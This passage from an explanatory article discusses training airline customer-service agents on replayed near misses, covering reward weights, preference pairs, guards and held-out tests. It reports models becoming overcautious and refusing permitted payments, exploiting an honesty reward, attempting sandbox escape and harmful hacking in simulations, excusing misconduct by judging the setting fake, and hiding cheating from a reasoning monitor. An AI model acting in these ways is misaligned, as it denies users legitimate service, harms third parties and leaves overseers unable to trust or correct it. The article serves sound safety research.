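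The airline could lower that charge. At a cent per lookup, looking up the booking would score about 0.001 points higher on average than skipping the lookup. Such a small advantage would be hard to detect in ordinary training because it shows up in only 1 run in 1,000, whereas it shows up in every replay with an old date. Alternatively, the airline could keep the charge and raise the weight. In this example, a weight of 1 percent has the same effect as a 10-point penalty for an improper refund.

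### When the weight is too high

Giving bad conditions too much weight in training makes the agent overcautious. Suppose the lookup tool is sometimes down. When it is, the agent can either cancel on the customer's word or hand the case to staff. Handing it over earns 0.7 points whether or not the customer is honest. The table shows which choice training would favour, with the original penalty of 0.01 per lookup.

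| Weight on old bookings | Lookup tool working | Lookup tool down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the true rate) | Skip the lookup | Cancel |
| 5% | Look up the booking | Cancel |
| 50% | Look up the booking | Hand over to staff |

With a weight of 50 percent, the agent would send 999 honest customers to staff for every dishonest one it stopped. Its real average reward during an outage would fall from 0.999 to 0.7.

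Needless checks arise in the same way. Suppose a second lookup of the payment record also carries a penalty of 0.01 and helps only when the booking record has the wrong date, which happens once in 100,000 bookings. If that fault has a weight above 1 percent in the replays, the agent will learn to make the second lookup every time.

Developers could easily make this mistake, because making half of the conditions bad is convenient for measuring a rate. Analysts reweight the results afterwards, and developers who train on replays have to do the same.

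### Corrected examples

The simplest way to train on a near miss is to show the model the right action. The airline would take the conversation up to the cancellation, write a lookup as the next step, and fine-tune the model to produce it.

Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, produced such corrections automatically. They turned recurring failures into small programs, each with a test for when to step in and a rule for changing the agent's next action. On questions that required web searches, a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 31.2 percent accuracy without the programs and 51.0 percent with them running live. Training on the corrected runs raised accuracy to 59.3 percent when the researchers kept only the best-scoring runs, and to 62.5 percent when GPT-4o also supplied reference runs. These scores measure correct answers and don't show whether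 the agent avoided harm.

Good examples alone may teach an agent little about what to avoid. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool results. A program called a gate, derived from a written policy, judged every tool call. Before training, the agent broke the policy in 37.2 percent of held-out runs. Fine-tuning on its own successes reduced this to 30.8 percent, and fine-tuning on only the successes that followed the policy reduced it to 28.8 percent. The filtering made little difference because most successes already followed the policy.

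### Preference pairs

Preference training shows the model two actions and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, built such pairs by branching from failed runs:

1. At each step, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions.
2. A scoring model picks out steps where the agent's action looks poor and an alternative looks good.
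3. The agent takes the alternative and finishes the task by itself.
4. If it succeeds, the alternative and the original action become a pair.

An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on these pairs scored 49.5 percent on 103 research questions, a relative gain of 37 percent. The pairs covered only 16 percent of the steps in the runs.

A near miss has no failure to start from, so the airline would first replay it with an old booking date to produce one. It could then pair a branch where the agent looks up the booking with one where it cancels without checking. It should also run several branches of each kind, because Canale and Soulis found in their placebo replays that an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try even when nothing has changed.

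Yu paired separate runs of the same task. In each pair, the preferred run succeeded without breaking the policy, and the rejected run broke it and was cut off right after the forbidden call. To find out why this worked, Yu kept the preferred runs the same and changed how the rejected ones were chosen.

| Rejected runs | Share that broke the policy | Violating runs after training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% |
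| Runs where the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% |
| Runs the gate rejected | 100% | 10.3% |

The more often the rejected runs contained a violation, the better the agent learned to avoid violations. Where those runs are cut may also matter. When Yu cut the gate's rejected runs at a random point instead of at the forbidden call, violations rose from 9.2 to 16.9 percent, though each figure comes from one training run. A replay search for near misses could supply this kind of data because it identifies the unchecked action as well as the bad run.

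Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding some tools entirely. After training, its permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, and the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 33.3 to 16.7 percent. Yu saw a more extreme case on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, using a different set of rules to label the pairs. The agent made no changes to any record in 60 conversations. It still passed 31.7 percent of them, presumably because the correct outcome was to change nothing, while the untrained model passed 21.7 percent. A developer who looked only at violations and pass rates could have mistaken this for progress.

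Yu concludes that an agent has to be trained on each restricted action in both permitted and forbidden contexts, although even that was not always enough. The airline can do this by replaying each conversation with two booking dates, today's and one from last week. After the lookup, the training should favor cancelling the booking made today and refusing to cancel the one made last week.

### Step-level rewards from replays

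Replays that measure the effect of a single decision can also supply a reward for it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, did this for coding agents with a method they call CRR. At up to four steps per run, CRR restores the state, has the agent try a different action and lets it finish. The reward for the original action is

credit = reward of the original run − reward of the branch.

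After 40 hours of training on the same machine, including time spent on replays, the agent trained with CRR fixed 41.7 percent of the software bugs in a standard test, compared with 36.7 percent for ordinary GRPO. In smaller runs, CRR's lead shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4 when the researchers made replays take twice as long, and it disappeared when replays took four times as long. The researchers used only tasks that gave consistent results over three reruns, so real systems could be harder.

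A single branch gives a noisy answer because the agent's later random choices differ too. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) removed much of this noise by reusing the original run's random numbers after the changed decision. In earlier methods, a longer answer in one turn shifted the numbers for later turns. Their system, TWICE, prevents this by labeling each random number by turn, line and position within the line.

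Sharing the random numbers cut the percentage of decisions given credit with the wrong sign from 21.7 to 6.9. On seven question sets that agents answered by searching, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 42.7 percent with TWICE, 40.3 percent with CRR and 37.4 percent with GRPO. TWICE works best when tools always return the same result for the same call. If they don't, the credit is still right on average but noisier.

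Both methods change the agent's decision and leave the world as it was, so neither would correct the airline's near miss. With an honest customer, a branch with the lookup earns 0.99 and a branch without it earns 1, which gives the lookup a credit of −0.01. With an old booking, the credit is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99. Averaging over both conditions gives

(1 − w) × (−0.01) + w × 0.99 = w − 0.01,

which is positive at the same threshold as before, a weight of 1 percent. Engineers would have to branch over the agent's decision and the unchecked fact together. That combination appears to be untried.

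The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers other ways to assign credit, including asking a model to judge intermediate steps and dividing the reward with Shapley values. The small error-finding model in *AgenTracer* learned from more than 2,000 labelled runs of six multi-agent systems, including successful runs in which the researchers had inserted a fault. Its feedback improved existing agent systems by 4.8 to 14.2 percent without changing their weights. Xu and Gao found that inserted faults left recognisable traces in a similar dataset, so the faults in this one might too.

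### New training environments

Developers can also build new tasks in which the model earns the reward only by acting carefully. Anthropic takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had early versions of these environments when it trained Mythos 5 but didn't use them for the final model, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake and doubts that they caused the laziness.

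To test the effect of these alignment environments, Anthropic compared two versions of the model that had split from the same point midway through training. It rated biased reasoning in simulated scenarios outside the training on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the split, and it fell to about 2.8 in the version trained with more of the environments and to 4.1 in the released Mythos 5.

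This is good evidence that lessons from one kind of task can carry over to another. But it comes from one pair of training runs, and the released model's training had also begun to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions. A language model did the scoring, and Anthropic picked scenarios that had produced biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models, which may have exaggerated the released model's disadvantage.

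Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In a simulation based on an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, the resulting model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight production models did. Rewarding lucky shortcuts could therefore affect a model's behavior far beyond the tasks where it learned them.

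### Changes without training

The airline may not need to train the model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested guards like ToolGuard's, which block calls that break the policy. They prevented a meaningful share of wrong outcomes on airline tasks and also helped on a separate set of tasks. Such a guard would prevent the original near miss from happening again, whatever the model had learned.

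Rules that are too strict can block valid calls. *NOMOS* (2026) replayed its rules over runs that had passed without them. One rule, which required the customer's confirmation before a booking, would have blocked five of the six booking calls in those runs. Some of those blocks may have been right, since a passing run can contain a violation. A developer should read such cases before using the rule to block calls or assign rewards.

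Warnings from a model can also make agents perform worse. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, a critic model scored 0.94 at predicting failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting it interrupt the agents cut one model's success rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected another's. Interruptions rescue some failing runs but derail others that would have succeeded. The paper recommends testing interruptions on 50 tasks first.

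Replays can help choose such changes. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built ContextEvo, which improves how an agent's software selects and summarises the information that the model sees. When it identifies missing or buried information as a possible cause of a failure, it replays the decision with the information edited and compares the model's next actions. The table shows the effect of leaving out these replays in a test on 46 long computer tasks.

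| Version | Tasks used to make the changes | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| ContextEvo | 47.0% | 43.1% |
| ContextEvo without replays | 48.6% | 35.3% |

Without replays, the changes suited the tasks they came from but harmed performance on new ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few tasks. Replays did not always prevent overfitting. In another test, with a different model and a set of search questions, the first round of changes raised scores by 10.5 points on the original tasks and lowered them by 6.1 on held-out ones.

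Blocking and training also work together. After Yu's training, a live gate intervened in 8.8 percent of runs instead of 39.2 percent. The airline should first block unchecked cancellations, then train the model for situations that no simple program covers.

### Memorising the incidents

An agent trained on the booking-date replays might memorise that one incident instead of learning to check facts before acting on them. For example, it might look up bookings before it cancels them, yet still move passengers to a flight without checking the flight's status.

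Yu tested for this by training on banking and travel tasks and testing on office tasks, which had their own rules. Violations on the office tasks fell from 34.8 to 16.7 percent, close to the 14.1 percent reached by training on all three. But most of the improvement involved tools that the office and travel tasks shared. Violations involving the shared email tool fell from 16.1 percent of runs to none, while those involving file deletion, which was not in the training tasks, rose from 3.9 to 8.3 percent. The training therefore carried over to new tasks, but it did not teach the agent to follow policy in general.

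### Learning surface cues

The agent may learn irrelevant cues in the replays instead of the intended lesson. If every altered booking is exactly seven days old, or the tool simulator formats its dates differently, the agent might check carefully only when it sees those cues.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how readily this happens. They trained agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematical problems, which don't. In one experiment, every factual question carried a meaningless tag containing "WEB_INDEX". After training, the agent searched the web on 40.1 percent of school mathematics problems that carried the tag and on 0.9 percent of the same problems without it. The effect appeared only for a tool the agent had learned to use well, so more capable agents may not be safer from it.

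The researchers removed the effect by having another model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 points for each unnecessary one. They showed the judge the question and the call, but not the outcome. This matters for near misses because a judge shown that the customer was honest could mark the lookup as unnecessary, and the penalty could then train the agent to rely on luck again.

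The airline should send altered and unaltered replays through the same simulator, so that the simulator's style doesn't reveal which replays were altered. It could also train a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of replay using text that should be irrelevant. If the classifier succeeds, the agent could learn to use the same cues.

Rewards for what the agent writes have a similar weakness. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model exploited it by adding too many disclaimers. It also began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training. The airline should therefore reward the lookup itself, not the agent's written claim that it verified the booking.

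### Recognising the test

An agent might also learn to be careful only when it suspects a test. Anthropic's rebuilt incident scenarios show how hard this is to rule out. Anthropic gave its models hacking exercises on a simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived someone or broke into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, the rate of severe harm was 82 percent for Mythos 5, 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1.

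Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to cause severe harm after reaching it. Mythos 5 also treated at least part of the setting as fake in every harmful run. In 24 percent of those runs, it accepted that the systems were real but assumed that the people were bots or actors.

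The lower rates are a real improvement on the same scenarios. They are weaker evidence of how the newer models would act if they believed the setting was real. The models correctly judged that it was simulated, and may have been able to tell because a language model wrote the messages from the supposed humans. Even if a model had treated the setting as real in 100 runs and harmed nobody, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 percent. However, the simulation adapted to draw out misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

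A separate test suggests that the improvement is broader. In coding tasks that a model could not finish without leaving its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. But that setting was simulated too. In UK AISI's replays, newer models also behaved better, but they suspected a test more often.

Training in simulations may encourage models to excuse bad behavior by saying that the situation is fake. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was fake. In one, it paid with a colleague's card because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic suggests that such training may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Near-miss training should therefore reward the same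 care whether or not the agent thinks the customer is real. Starting from real conversations also helps, since OpenAI's models rarely thought those were tests.

### Hiding the reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch the agent deciding to skip a check. If training penalises the agent for writing such thoughts, it may stop writing them but still skip the check. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) demonstrated this on coding tasks. The researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Light pressure helped, but under heavier pressure the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to.

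Keeping reasoning out of the reward has proved difficult. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had found that several software faults had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's reasoning. In April, it stopped changing its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During that time, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems including broken tasks and rewards that models could exploit. The accident shows that a developer can unintentionally create pressure for a model to hide its reasoning, though it does not show that any model learned to do so.

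Anthropic later added a monitor to stop models from escaping their training environments, and modified it to avoid rewarding evasion. For near misses, the airline can avoid much of this problem by basing the reward only on tool calls and their results.

### A held-out test for near-miss training

A good test has to distinguish these failures from real improvement. The airline should plan the test before making any replays, because two replays of the same conversation are too similar to train on one and test on the other.

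The airline could hold out whole families of incidents for testing, where a family contains every near miss with the same missing check. For example, it could train on near misses where the agent didn't check the booking date or payment method, and test on those where it didn't check the flight status or customer identity. Yu's test on office tasks is close to this, although its training and test sets shared some tools. The airline should also set one family aside until the end, because developers who repeatedly pick the version with the best test score will gradually overfit to the test set too.

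The test could use whole types of perturbation that were left out of training. For example, if training changes facts in the database, the test could make a tool fail or have a colleague edit the record halfway through. Yu ran an easier test, which used the same kind of malicious instruction as training but worded it in a new style, and violations fell from 37.7 to 11.0 percent.

Near misses should be counted by a detector that was not used in training, because an agent can learn the blind spots of the program that scores it. Yu used the same gate for training and for counting violations, but also used a separate program to measure successful attacks. The rate of successful attacks fell from 12.4 to 0.5 percent, so the agent had not merely learned to satisfy the gate. *PolicyGuide* (2026) measures near misses in every system with the same fixed set of checks. Those checks cover only whether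 the agent read the required records before a successful change, so people should also read a random sample of runs.

To measure over-caution, the airline needs a set of test conversations with honest customers who are entitled to a refund, and should count how often the agent refuses them, transfers them to staff or makes needless lookups. With 1,000 such conversations before training and 1,000 after, it would detect a rise in refusals from 1 to 3 percent about nine times in ten. Yu's count of permitted actions, a similar measure, revealed the agent that had stopped making payments.

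Before release, the airline should write down how often it expects the trained agent to skip the lookup. Suppose it uses replays to forecast 2 percent, or 200 of the first 10,000 requests, but the agent skips the lookup in 900. The agent may have recognised the replays, or the replays may have differed from the real system in some other way. Replaying the new conversations unchanged would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent skips the lookup in 9 percent of those replays too, the original forecast probably used the wrong mix of requests. If the rate is 2 percent, something about the replays makes the agent behave better.

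The results would suggest different explanations:

| Result after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer skipped checks in trained families only | The agent memorised the incidents |
| Fewer skipped checks only with the training simulator | It learned the simulator's surface cues |
| Fewer skipped checks in replays but not in real use | It recognises the replays |
| The reasoning monitor raises fewer flags, but skipped checks stay as common | It hides its reasoning |
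| Fewer skipped checks and fewer correct refunds | It became overcautious |

Researchers have tried most of these parts separately, but apparently not together on an agent trained on near misses. The largest gap is the comparison with real use. OpenAI has compared forecasts of its chat models' behaviour with how they later behaved, but it used the replays only to measure those models. If a developer also trains on replays, good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, so the comparison with real use matters more.
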